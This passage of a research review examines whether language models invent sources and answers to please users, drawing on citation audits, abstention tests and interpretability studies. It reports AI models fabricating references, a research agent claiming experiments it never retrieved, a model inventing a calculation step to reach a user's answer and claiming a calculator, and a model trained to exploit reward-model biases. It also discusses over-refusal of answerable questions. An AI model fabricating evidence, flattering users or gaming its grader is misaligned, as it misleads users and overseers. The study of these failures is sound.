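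Missing inputs are an especially clear test because the model needs no knowledge of the world to see that nobody attached a file. Human raters can also check this easily. If preference training mainly encourages claims that raters can't check, it should cause fewer inventions about missing files than about obscure supplement trials. The difference between Anthropic's two sets of prompts doesn't test this prediction, since raters could check both.

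A model that handles missing inputs better isn't necessarily more willing to admit ignorance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 misrepresented files, tool results and earlier messages significantly less than previous models in about 4,100 simulated investigations. These results are scores out of ten, not rates of invention. But when Mythos 5.1 answered factual questions without looking anything up, it abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Similarly, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but made slightly more false factual claims.

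### Permission to abstain

Telling a model that it may or should abstain is an easy way to test whether it could have recognised the problem. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested three older OpenAI models with an instruction to abstain when evidence was missing. On a set of 50 items, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never answered when they should have abstained, while GPT-3.5-turbo made that error 6% of the time. But GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. With so few items, the true error rate could be 6% or higher even when the observed rate is zero.

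Instructing a model to abstain can do more harm than good if it also makes the model refuse questions it could answer. Suppose that 10 of every 100 questions are about nonexistent things, and that a model normally invents answers to four of them. If the instruction prevents all four inventions but makes the model decline 10% of the other 90 questions, users lose nine good answers. The instruction is then worthwhile only if an invention is more than 2.25 times as harmful as a missing answer. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) similarly warns that checking premises poorly makes models worse at answering ordinary questions.

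To measure the effect of permitting a model to say it cannot answer, researchers need to ask the same questions with and without that permission. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tells every model, "If you do not know it well enough, state that you cannot answer", so it does not provide this comparison. Kalai and colleagues varied their instructions, and the models abstained more as the stated penalty for errors rose, though not enough.

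If permission greatly reduces invention, the model could probably recognise the problem already but took the request as calling for an answer anyway. That is consistent with a habit learned from raters who disliked "I don't know", but also with ordinary instruction-following. Dasu and colleagues suggest having programming tools ask whether a task is feasible before asking for the code, and Jung and Gonen's results suggest this could help a good deal. Jung and Gonen also note that commercial chatbots often avoid the mistake when they search the web first and find nothing.

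### A premise the user hopes is false

None of these tests varies what the user hopes is true. Someone who asks how to use a package presumably wants it to exist, so an invented answer both gives them the instructions they asked for and matches their hope. To separate the two, a test would need to include some users who hope that what they ask about does not exist.

Suppose that researchers make up a supplement called Drelvane, check that nobody sells anything by that name, and send these messages in separate conversations:

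- "I heard that Drelvane was recalled in 2021. I hope that's right, because I've been telling my brother to stop taking it. Why was it recalled?"
- "I heard that Drelvane was recalled in 2021. I hope that's wrong, because I've just bought a year's supply. Why was it recalled?"

Both users report the same rumour and ask the same question, and the honest reply to both is that the model knows of no such supplement. An invented reason for the recall suits only the user with the brother. An invented reassurance, such as that Drelvane passed its safety tests and is still on sale, suits only the user with the year's supply. The replies might look like this (the numbers are made up):

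| Reply | Hopes there was a recall | Hopes there wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Invents a reason for the recall | 64% | 36% |
| Invents a reassurance | 16% | 24% |
| Knows of no such supplement | 20% | 40% |

When the user hopes there was a recall, 64 of the 80 inventions (80%) support one, compared with 36 of 60 (60%) when the user hopes there wasn't. Directional fit is the difference, 20 percentage points. A test that used only the message about the brother would have shown that the model invented something 80% of the time, but not whether the user's hope contributed.

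The user with the year's supply also receives fewer inventions overall, 60% instead of 80%. The lower rate may reflect what this user hopes to hear rather than greater honesty, because "I know of no such supplement" casts doubt on the recall. When the thing asked about doesn't exist, the honest reply always suits a user who hopes the premise is false. The share of inventions that support the recall is therefore a better guide to directional fit than the rate of abstention.

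The invented reasons may differ too. A model could report a recall to both users but attribute it to liver damage in one case and a misprinted label in the other. The two messages also aren't perfectly matched, since "I hope that's wrong" might prompt the model to check the rumour more carefully. Attributing the same hopes to a stranger would help separate this effect from a tendency to please the user.

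## Audits of invented references

When a user asks about a real supplement instead of a made-up one, someone has to check whether the trials the chatbot cites exist. References are well suited to checking because library databases record published papers, and researchers have now checked more than a hundred thousand references supplied by language models. They have learned a good deal about how often models invent sources and what the inventions consist of, but very little about which side of a question the invented sources take.

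### From prompt to verdict

*Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) is an early audit that many later ones build on. Walters and Wilder told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as an academic researcher and write a paper, citing at least five scholarly sources, on each of 42 subjects, including the health effects of e-cigarettes and the original purpose of Stonehenge. They then extracted all 636 references and searched for each one in Google Scholar, PubMed, publishers' websites and other catalogues. If they found a work with much the same title and authors, they classified the reference as real and noted any mistakes in its details. Otherwise, they checked the journal issue where the article should have been before classifying the reference as fabricated.

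GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. One of GPT-3.5's papers came with a note that its bibliography entries were samples and "not meant to represent actual sources".

Checking by hand takes too long for a large audit, so most researchers now use a program to compare each reference with the closest record in a database. The result depends heavily on how close a match they require. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 references from ten models and scored each match as

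score = 0.6 × title similarity + 0.2 × author overlap + 0.2 × agreement on the year

with every part on a scale from 0 to 100. A reference with the right authors and year but a title similarity of only 50 scores 30 + 20 + 20 = 70. Naser's main analysis requires a score of 80, so this reference counts as invented, and on that basis the models invented between 11% and 57% of their references. With a cut-off of 65, the range is 9% to 24%. The lower figures are probably closer to the truth, because when Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that scored between the two cut-offs, 71 turned out to be real. The formula can also err in the other direction. A real title with the right year and entirely false authors scores 60 + 0 + 20 = 80 and passes as real.

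Researchers can also audit the reference lists of published papers, where invented references are rare and checking errors therefore matter even more. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, initially reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 surveys of research on language models could not be traced. Most of these were real works whose details the software had garbled when reading PDFs. A second audit, which used the surveys' source files and a manual check, found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. None of them was among the 939 that the first audit had flagged.

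### How often models invent references

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, took 69 passages from published papers, removed one reference from each and asked 26 models to supply it. The models were released between March 2023 and May 2026 and had no web search. In 55% of 24,518 replies, they named a paper that the researchers couldn't find in any of four databases. The rate was 35% for the five models released in 2026. Rates for individual models ranged from 10% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98% for Ministral 3B, a very small model.

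Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest overall rate of invented references, largely because it declined 52% of the requests. It invented 21% of the references it did supply, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined, invented 13%. If Opus 4.8 mostly declined the harder requests, this gap would likely be wider had both models answered the same ones.

Other audits have produced very different rates. According to *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, the chatbot invented 7% of the 2,736 references it gave for 70 recommendations in orthopaedic guidelines, though fewer than half of the references were correct in every detail. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) examined 641 references that mid-2025 models supplied but a human reviewer did not. Few were invented, but 408 were real papers with at least one wrong detail. *GhostCite*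 (2026) reports rates from 14% to 95% across 13 models. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) reports more verifiable references from that model at higher reasoning effort.

Models that search the web still invent sources. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked about 23,000 web addresses that ten commercial products had cited in answers to research questions. They counted an address as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, had no copy of it. Depending on the product, 3% to 13% of addresses were invented by this definition. They regard these figures as lower bounds, but the archive never saved some real pages, and any of those that didn't work would be wrongly counted as invented.

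Two of the products were deep research agents, which run many searches before writing a long report. Together they invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. The gap comes entirely from Google's agent, which invented 13.3% and supplied nearly three quarters of the two agents' addresses. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5%. In the physics audit, too, a deep research agent made fewer errors than ordinary chat models. So there is little reason to think research agents in general invent more.

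Rao and colleagues also gave three models a tool for checking links, which cut the share of dead links in the models' answers at least sixfold. But a working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

### How models assemble a reference

Most invented references contain real parts. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, found 30 fabricated references in 14 published papers on computing education. The researchers could find no trace of the works cited in 13 of them. The other 17 combined a real title with at least some false authors. One of these credited a paper to three prominent scholars in the field who had not written it.

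İlter calls such combinations chimeric references. One example credits Lin, Chen and Liu with a paper on spoken language understanding called "ContrastiveMix". The real ContrastiveMix, by Do, Lee and Hwang, is about finding documents across languages. The journals are usually real as well. Only 2% of the invented articles in Walters and Wilder's audit were attributed to journals that don't exist.

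Models make similar mistakes about papers that do exist. In the audit by Topaz and colleagues, references that led to a real paper gave the right journal 97% of the time and the right year 96% of the time, but the right list of authors only 52% of the time. Typically the model gave the correct first author and made up the others.

We can explain these patterns without supposing that the model is trying to please anyone. A model writes a reference one token at a time, so the probability of the whole is a product such as

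P(reference) = P(authors | request) × P(title | request, authors) × P(journal | request, authors, title)

with further factors for the year and page numbers. Training text contains a great many references in which sleep researchers publish in sleep journals. Each factor can therefore be fairly high even if nobody ever published that combination. After a request about a supplement and sleep, the likeliest surnames, title words and journals all come from sleep research, so the invented trial of 84 adults would be on topic whatever the user hoped. Every work cited in Walters and Wilder's audit, real or invented, was at least broadly relevant to its subject.

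The false co-authors are good evidence for this explanation, because hardly any user wants a paper's co-authors to be wrong. The same goes for another reply that Topaz and colleagues describe, which gave the exact title of a study on fat tissue and the heart but the identification number of a paper on orthodontics.

Invented references also change from one attempt to the next. In Naser's audit, 29% of the references that a model gave in only one of three attempts were real, compared with 89% of those it gave at least twice. Fifty of the passages used by Topaz and colleagues contained a fabricated reference when published, but the models generally invented different ones to fill the gap. This suggests that the model has no settled answer, and a user's hopes should have the most room to influence the result when that is the case.

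Assembling references from real parts could also affect which findings they appear to support. One of İlter's chimeric references is titled "Large Language Models Have General Value-Based Biases". It resembles a real article reporting that language models contain human-like biases about right and wrong, so the distorted title keeps the original's finding. If models often keep findings this way, the trials they invent will tend to have the same results as real ones, whatever the user hopes.

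### Obscure subjects and demanding prompts

Models invent more references on topics that their training text covers less. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o wrote literature reviews on three psychiatric disorders and invented 6% of its references on major depression, but 28 to 29% on the two less familiar disorders. Naser's strict count shows a similar pattern across fields, from 27% in language technology and AI to 50% in structural engineering.

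Asking for recent work causes the same difficulty. Every model in Naser's audit invented more references when asked for "recent and influential" works than when asked for "seminal and foundational" ones. The overall rates were 74% and 55%, both well above the 42% for all the references together. The 42% must therefore come from a different set of references, so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size.

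Web search helps only partly. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked three models with search for the full citation details of 931 real papers, giving them each paper's title and authors. The models got 84% of the details right, but they were 28 percentage points less accurate on recent papers than on famous older ones.

Conditions in the prompt can have a large effect. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, asked four older models for evidence on 144 claims. Without extra conditions, their program classified between 16% and 44% of each model's references as fabricated and about half as unresolved. When the prompt limited the years of publication, the share of Claude Sonnet's references that they could confirm fell from 38% to 12%, and GPT-4o's from 24% to 2%. Yet at most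 3% of the references fell outside the permitted years.

The models met the easy condition, a suitable year, at the expense of the more important one, that the paper exists. This looks like answer fit on a small scale. But all the permitted periods ended in 2025 and typically covered only five years, so the models may just have been trained on less of such recent work. Limiting the search to 1995–2000 would help separate the two explanations.

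Asking for more references did not always lower the share that could be confirmed. When Zhao and colleagues asked for a broad survey with eight references instead of a paragraph with five, the confirmed share rose to 48% for Claude Sonnet but fell from 9% to 2% for Qwen 2.5, a much smaller model. Sonnet could evidently cite more real papers than the shorter request called for.

Naser also put the same questions to the ten models without asking for references. Their 3,030 replies contained no formal references, and Naser concludes that the request causes the fabrication. This supports the idea that invented references are a form of answer fit. However, the program that searched the replies counted a reference only if it had at least two formal features, such as a journal name and an author with a year, so it would have missed a vague claim that "recent trials show a benefit".

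### Which side the sources take

None of the researchers behind these audits recorded whether the invented sources supported or contradicted a claim. Most of their requests couldn't have revealed directional fit in any case:

| Audit | What the models had to supply | Side favoured by the request |
|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | Sources for a paper answering a question | Usually neither |
| Topaz and colleagues | The missing reference in a published passage | Often the passage's own |
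| Naser | Recent or seminal works on a subject | Neither |
| Zhao and colleagues | Evidence on a claim | The claim's, when the question is what supports it |
| Rao and colleagues | Links for answers to research questions | Usually neither |

No audit found so far asks a model for sources that support a claim and, in a separate conversation, for sources that refute it.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, come closest to measuring which side a source takes. They removed sentences with citations from 1,746 papers on language technology and had six models write replacements, citing papers the models chose. Another model labelled each sentence as supporting, contrasting or merely mentioning the cited work, where "supporting" means that the cited work agrees with the paper citing it.

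Of the citations human authors wrote, 21% were supporting and 19% were contrasting. Only 11 to 17% of the models' citations were contrasting, and five of the six models wrote a larger share of supporting citations than people did, up to 41%. The models replaced a contrasting sentence with a supporting one in 13 to 31% of cases and did the reverse in 4 to 8%.

The models therefore favored the author whose paper they were completing, as we would expect if helpfulness pressures shaped their citations toward what that author wanted. But they were given only one sentence on either side of the gap, which makes it hard to identify papers that disagree. Liu and colleagues didn't reverse any paper's claims, so they can't distinguish siding with the author from a general preference for positive language. They also don't report separate results for invented references. Depending on the model, 18 to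 61% of the references had no match in their database, compared with 13% of the human authors' references, and they excluded unmatched references from their later analyses.

### An experiment that the agent never found

A fabrication can favor one answer even when the user hasn't. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests how well language models can spot research agents' errors, includes several real errors as case studies. One agent was asked "Does p53 regulate myc in *Drosophila melanogaster*?", a question about two fruit fly genes that doesn't hint at a preferred answer.

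While working on this question, the agent repeatedly failed to open the relevant papers and relied on search result snippets instead. According to one snippet, an excess of p53 did not appear to affect the level of Myc. In its final answer, the agent claimed that "recent large-scale genomic experiments confirm" that p53 does not directly control myc, although it had not retrieved any such experiments.

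The invented evidence supported the agent's own conclusion, not a result the user had hoped for. Ordinary text continuation could explain this, since scientific writing usually follows a conclusion with evidence for it. If so, a user's hopes could still influence fabrications indirectly, by changing the model's conclusion and with it the evidence the model invents, even if the model has no separate tendency to invent what the user wants.

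The researchers chose this single case to illustrate a type of error, so it doesn't show how often the error happens. The agent also referred to a kind of experiment rather than a particular paper. Such experiments may exist, and the model may have come across them in training. If so, the agent was wrong to present them as part of its research, but it did not make them up.

### Invented court cases

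Rao and colleagues mention *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the best-known example of lawyers submitting invented sources to a court. The court penalised a New York lawyer over a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The cases helped the lawyer's client, but the lawyer had asked for decisions in which an airline's bankruptcy paused the deadline for suing it, so the favourable results are another example of answer fit.

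Even if every lawyer asked neutral questions, most of the invented cases in court filings would favour the client, because lawyers keep what helps them. Let p be the share of a model's invented cases that favour the client, k₁ the chance that the lawyer uses a favourable one, and k₂ the chance that the lawyer uses an unfavourable one. Then

favourable share in filings = p × k₁ / (p × k₁ + (1 − p) × k₂)

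Suppose that lawyers use 90% of the favourable cases and 5% of the unfavourable ones. The favourable share in filings is then 95% if the model has no bias (p = 50%), 99% if it favours the client (p = 80%), and 89% if it leans against the client (p = 30%). Court filings would look much the same in all three situations.

Collections of court rulings on invented cases include only inventions somebody noticed, and the opposing side has more reason to look up a case that hurts it than one that helps it. Rulings can show that lawyers file invented cases, but we would need the original conversations, including the cases the lawyer discarded, to find out whether the model favours the client. Audits of published papers have a similar limitation, since authors also choose which of a chatbot's suggestions to keep.

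### An audit that records stance

An audit could measure directional fit with modest changes to existing methods. Researchers would start with claims for which published reviews list the real studies on each side, such as the claim that a particular supplement improves sleep. The evidence should be mostly favourable for some claims, mostly unfavourable for others and evenly split for the rest.

For each claim, the model would receive these messages in separate conversations, many times each:

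- "Which studies support the claim that this supplement improves sleep?"
- "Which studies contradict the claim that this supplement improves sleep?"
- "Which studies have tested whether this supplement improves sleep?"
- The same neutral question, after "I hope it works, because I've just bought a year's supply."
- The same neutral question, after "I hope it doesn't work, because my brother keeps telling me to buy it."

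Comparing the requests for support with the requests for contradiction would show whether answer fit is equally strong for both sides. Comparing the two messages that express a hope would measure directional fit.

Every message should ask for up to five studies and say that fewer or none is acceptable. Walters and Wilder asked for at least five references and Zhao and colleagues for an exact number, which encourages a model that can produce only two real ones to invent the rest. Titles often don't state a study's result, so the messages should also ask for each study's main finding in one sentence. They should not ask for an overall conclusion, because the model might then invent evidence to match it, as the fruit fly agent seems to have done.

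After checking which studies exist, the researchers would give coders each study's title and reported finding. Real and invented studies should be mixed so that the coders can't tell them apart. The coders would mark each finding as favourable, unfavourable or neither. They wouldn't see the user's message, because knowing what the user hoped for might lead them to read that hope into an ambiguous finding, which would introduce a demand effect.

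People should do at least part of this coding, because even the best language model tested in *Time to REFLECT* succeeded less than 55% of the time at scoring a sound piece of research above a copy with a deliberate error.

The real studies provide a baseline. These made-up figures show how it would work:

| Share of cited studies that favour the supplement | User hopes it works | User hopes it doesn't | Difference |
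|---|---|---|---|
| Real studies | 70% | 55% | 15 points |
| Invented studies | 80% | 45% | 35 points |

In this example, the model's choice of real studies shifts by 15 points to suit the user, and its inventions shift by 35 points, so the inventions follow the user's hope considerably more. The researchers should also compare each real study's reported finding with the actual one, because a model could cite a genuine trial and invent its result.

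The comparison can mislead when one side of a claim has few real studies. If a supplement has twenty favourable trials and one unfavourable one, a model can cite real trials to a hopeful user but soon has to invent some for a sceptical user. The evenly split claims avoid most of this problem. For other claims, reporting how many studies the model invented for each user would help to reveal it.

The researchers would need about 375 invented studies for each hope to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 55% to 65%. If the model invented 35% of the studies it cited, as the 2026 models that Topaz and colleagues tested did, they would have to collect about 1,100 cited studies for each hope. They would actually need more, because inventions about the same claim tend to resemble one another, but the audit would still be much smaller than Naser's.

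Some of the work could begin without running any models. Walters and Wilder published all 84 of their generated papers, which contain 195 invented references, and Naser released a much larger collection. Coding those references for stance would show which way invented references lean when the user hasn't indicated a preferred answer.

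## Evidence from inside the model

A list of invented references doesn't show how a model came to invent them, so some researchers study the calculations behind each word. They do this partly to find out whether something similar happens inside a model when it invents an answer and when it gives in to its user.

### Reading and altering a model's activity

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. At each layer, every token has a list of several thousand numbers, called its activations, which the layer updates and passes on. Neurons, small units that each combine their inputs into a single number, do part of the updating. Attention heads do another part by carrying information from earlier tokens to later ones.

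To read this activity, researchers collect activations from two kinds of reply, such as correct and incorrect ones, and fit a simple formula called a probe:

score = w₁ × a₁ + w₂ × a₂ + w₃ × a₃ + …

Each a is an activation, and the weights w are chosen so that incorrect replies tend to score higher. If the probe also works on new replies, the activations contain information about correctness, but the model may not use it.

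To find out whether the model uses it, researchers alter the activity while the model is writing. They can multiply a neuron's output by zero to switch it off or by three to amplify it, or they can add a whole pattern of activity, called a steering vector. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to make one. Researchers run a model on replies that show a trait and on replies that show its opposite, then average the activations for each set. Subtracting the opposite's average from the trait's average gives a direction in the space of possible activations. Adding this vector should strengthen the trait, and subtracting it should weaken the trait.

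### Neurons that predict wrong answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched six open models for neurons that contribute more when the model gives a wrong answer. They asked each trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong, leaving out those on which it admitted ignorance. For each neuron, they measured

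contribution = size of the neuron's own output / size of its layer's total output

while the model was writing the key words of its answer. They then fitted a probe with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The neurons that kept a positive weight, which they call H-Neurons, made up between 1 and 35 of every 100,000.

The researchers also tried the trivia probe on questions about made-up things, such as who manufactures a medicine called "volor pri octacap". The table gives the percentage of replies that it classified correctly, along with the result for a probe using the same number of random neurons:

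| Model | Trivia, H-Neurons | Made-up things, H-Neurons | Made-up things, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4 | 91.1 | 80.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0 | 86.6 | 57.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9 | 71.9 | 56.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 | 95.9 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 | 43.1 | 50.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 | 96.7 | 69.6 |

The H-Neurons detected fabrications well and beat the random neurons in five of the six models, but they did worse than guessing in Llama 3.1 8B. The task may also have been fairly easy. The honest reply to a question about a nonexistent medicine is presumably an admission of ignorance, which looks very different from the name of a manufacturer. That would explain why even random neurons were 81% accurate in Mistral 7B.

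Good detection doesn't show that the neurons have anything to do with pleasing the user. The questions that a model always gets wrong are probably about subjects unfamiliar to it, so a neuron that merely responds to unfamiliarity could have been selected.

### Amplifying the neurons

To find out what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activity by factors from 0 to 3 and measured how often each model

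- accepted a false premise, such as that cats have feathers;
- adopted a false statement in the prompt, such as one about Marie Curie;
- abandoned a correct answer when the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

All three generally became more common as the factor rose, and so did a fourth measure, compliance with harmful requests. The average slope was about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. These are probably percentage points per unit of the factor, in which case tripling the neurons' activity added only about five or six points. The increase was not always steady. Gemma 3 4B accepted wrong corrections more often at first, then less often as the factor kept rising.

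Gao and colleagues conclude that H-Neurons carry a general tendency toward "over-compliance", which means satisfying a request at the expense of truth or safety. On this view, a model that lacks the information to answer a question invents an answer because the user expects one. Fabrication and sycophancy would then have a common source.

The experiments support this for answer fit more than for directional fit. Someone who asks about a cat's feathers has no obvious preferred answer, and a user who asks "Are you sure?" rejects an answer without naming a better one. Neurons that only made the model more likely to continue with an answer than to stop and object would produce much the same results. Researchers could test this by amplifying the neurons in two conversations about an obscure supplement, one with a user who hopes it works and one with a user who hopes it doesn't. If the neurons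 only promote answering, the model should invent more trials for both users. If they promote accommodation, the invented results should also differ more between the two users.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the procedure on two small models, Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, and replicated the detection result. In the ordinary Gemma model, the probe ranked a wrong answer above a right one 81% of the time on trivia, 97% on biomedical questions, and only 63% on a set of web questions. Guessing would give 50%.

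Of the 22 neurons that the probe selected across the three sets of questions, 19 had close substitutes among the unselected neurons (a correlation in activity above 0.7). When several neurons carry nearly the same information, the penalty tends to keep one of them more or less arbitrarily. A list of H-Neurons is therefore better understood as a sample from a larger group than as the place where hallucination happens.

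Switching the neurons off lowered accuracy slightly. In the ordinary model, accuracy on trivia fell by 2.4 percentage points, from 49.6% to 47.2%. In the medical model, accuracy on biomedical questions fell by 0.9 points. Switching off random neurons in the same layers also lowered trivia accuracy, to 48.2%, so over half of the 2.4-point drop may come from disturbing those layers, regardless of which neurons are switched off.

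Removing neurons associated with errors made the models less accurate. Cavus and colleagues scored refusals as wrong, so part of the drop could come from the models refusing more often. That would fit the claim about compliance, since a less compliant model might say "I don't know" even when its guess would have been right. However, doubling the neurons' activity also lowered accuracy, by 0.6 and 1.9 points, which more refusals wouldn't easily explain. Cavus and colleagues did not test whether the changes had damaged the models' general abilities. Because of their scoring, some of the "hallucinated" replies they used to find the neurons may also have been refusals, which Gao and colleagues had left out.

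In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) fitted probes for six subjects in five small models. A probe ranked a wrong answer above a right one 78% of the time in the subject it came from, but only 56% of the time in another. Differences between the tasks may explain why the trivia probe still worked on biomedical questions. Gao and colleagues' tests all asked for short facts, whereas the six subjects included judging the mood of financial news and spotting flaws in computer code. Probes transferred best between law and science. Vaddi and Vaddi attribute this to shared logical reasoning, but a simpler explanation may be that both tests are multiple choice.

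When Vaddi and Vaddi switched the neurons off or tripled their activity in three of the models, error rates changed by less than one percentage point. They conclude that H-Neurons are markers of hallucination but do not offer a way to control it. This is reasonable for wrong answers, but most of their tasks gave a model little opportunity to abstain or make anything up, so the tasks hardly tested the kind of compliance that Gao and colleagues measured.

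### An origin before preference training

Gao and colleagues also applied their probes, unchanged, to the base models behind the six chatbots. The probes predicted errors better than chance in every base model. In most of the models, the later training altered the H-Neurons less than it altered other neurons.

If neurons whose activity predicts fabrication exist before anyone has rewarded the model for being helpful, preference training can't have created them. This counts against the simplest version of the helpfulness explanation, in which models make things up because raters taught them to. It also agrees with the proof by Kalai and colleagues that base models will make errors even without preference training.

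The neurons' early origin doesn't show that preference training is harmless. Gao and colleagues found that the neurons predict errors in base models, but they amplified them only in the finished chatbots, so they didn't test whether the neurons make a base model compliant. As the earlier formula shows, preference training multiplies the probabilities of replies that a model could already produce, so it needs an existing tendency to work on. We should expect an early origin if preference training strengthens a habit instead of creating one.

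Research on sycophancy makes a similar distinction between having a tendency and acting on it. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted a direction for sycophancy from versions of OLMo 3 saved during pretraining. They had each version continue descriptions of a sycophantic character and of a character with the opposite trait. A usable direction appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, and directions from early in pretraining could still steer the finished chatbot. But a model must represent flattery to write a convincing flatterer, so finding such a direction doesn't show that the model itself tends to flatter.

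Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining establishes the persona and later training only adjusts its strength. In OLMo 3, steering toward sycophancy had less effect after the preference stage than before it. Yang and colleagues found that OLMo 3 became slightly more sycophantic at that stage. These results are compatible, because a model can become harder to steer toward sycophancy and still be slightly more sycophantic without steering.

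Yang and colleagues also used a sycophancy direction to examine the training data. Examples from the fine-tuning and preference stages activated the direction about equally in two of the three model families, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. In all three families, the preference-stage replies that judges chose activated it more on average than the ones they rejected, so the preference stage did push toward sycophancy. The direction is an imperfect measure of sycophancy. The highest-scoring data contained many named characters and words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly measure cheerfulness.

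Yang and colleagues also point out that a sizable part of the fine-tuning data was written by other language models that had already been through preference training. Raters' preferences could therefore reach a new model through this data, before its own preference training begins. A habit that appears before that stage may still reflect human preferences.

### The "can't answer" pathway

Fine-tuning can also teach a model not to answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chatbot from Anthropic. They approximated its neurons with 30 million units called features, many of which respond to a recognisable idea, and mapped how the features activate or suppress each other. They then checked the map by altering features in the original model. They estimate that the method gave satisfying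 insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they describe are successes.

When the researchers gave the model the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked the question in a chat format, it replied that it could find no record of a sports figure by that name. In the chat, a group of "can't answer" features appeared to be active by default. Features for familiar names suppressed them, which allowed the model to answer that Michael Jordan plays basketball. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

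A fabrication can therefore occur when a name is familiar but the answer isn't. The researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and they held back the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined without any intervention when they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the work.

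The user in this case didn't seem to want one paper over another, and misplaced familiarity is enough to explain the answer. The same thing could happen when the model recognises a supplement but can't recall any trials of it. This may be one reason why models in *HalluHard* abstained more on invented works than on obscure real ones.

In this model, behaving as an assistant came with a default against answering, which complicates the idea that training a model to be helpful simply makes it answer more. The comparison is indirect, since the pickleball reply came from the finished model working on plain text, not from a true base model. The account of the pathway is also incomplete. The researchers had to alter the features quite strongly to change the reply, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

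### Working backward from the user's answer

The most direct picture of directional fit comes from a piece of arithmetic. A user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation that involved multiplying cos(23423) by 5, and mentioned having worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate this cosine directly. It wrote out its steps anyway, giving the cosine as 0.8, which leads to 4 when multiplied by 5. (With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755.)

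Lindsey and colleagues found that the model had started from the user's suggested answer of 4 and divided it by 5 to get 0.8, inventing a step that would lead to that answer. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the reply away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's written steps consistently ended at the new one.

When the user suggested no answer, the model seemed to guess the cosine and claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. Lindsey and colleagues call this bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. When the problem needed only an easy square root, the model calculated it and reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested. So the user's suggestion determined the result only when the model couldn't work it out. A model could invent the trial of 84 adults in a similar way, by starting from "it works" and making up a study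 that leads to that conclusion.

However, the user reported a result rather than a hope. A model that can't do the calculation might reasonably rely on an answer from someone who says they have done it, although presenting an invented step as a calculation is still fabrication. Lindsey and colleagues also couldn't explain why the model attended to the user's answer, because their method doesn't trace how attention forms. They suggest that features related to sycophancy, or just to using hints, might be involved. The trace therefore shows how a fabrication can come to match what a user has said, but not whether preference training is responsible.

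The same researchers examined a model more clearly linked to what raters reward. Its developers had trained it on documents describing supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and had rewarded it for exploiting some of them. A feature representing these biases was active in all 100 chat prompts they tried, but in only one of the same prompts without the chat format. The model also did things it had never been rewarded for, such as adding a verse about the task to the end of a poem. Suppressing the features for reward-model biases cut the probability of that extra verse from about 48% to 12%. A model can therefore have a general aim of pleasing the grader that researchers can detect inside it. But the developers trained that aim in deliberately, so the result doesn't show that ordinary preference training produces it.

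### Shared and separate directions

If fabrication and sycophancy have a common source, their directions inside the model should be similar. Researchers compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Most comparisons so far are between different kinds of sycophancy or between sycophancy and lying.

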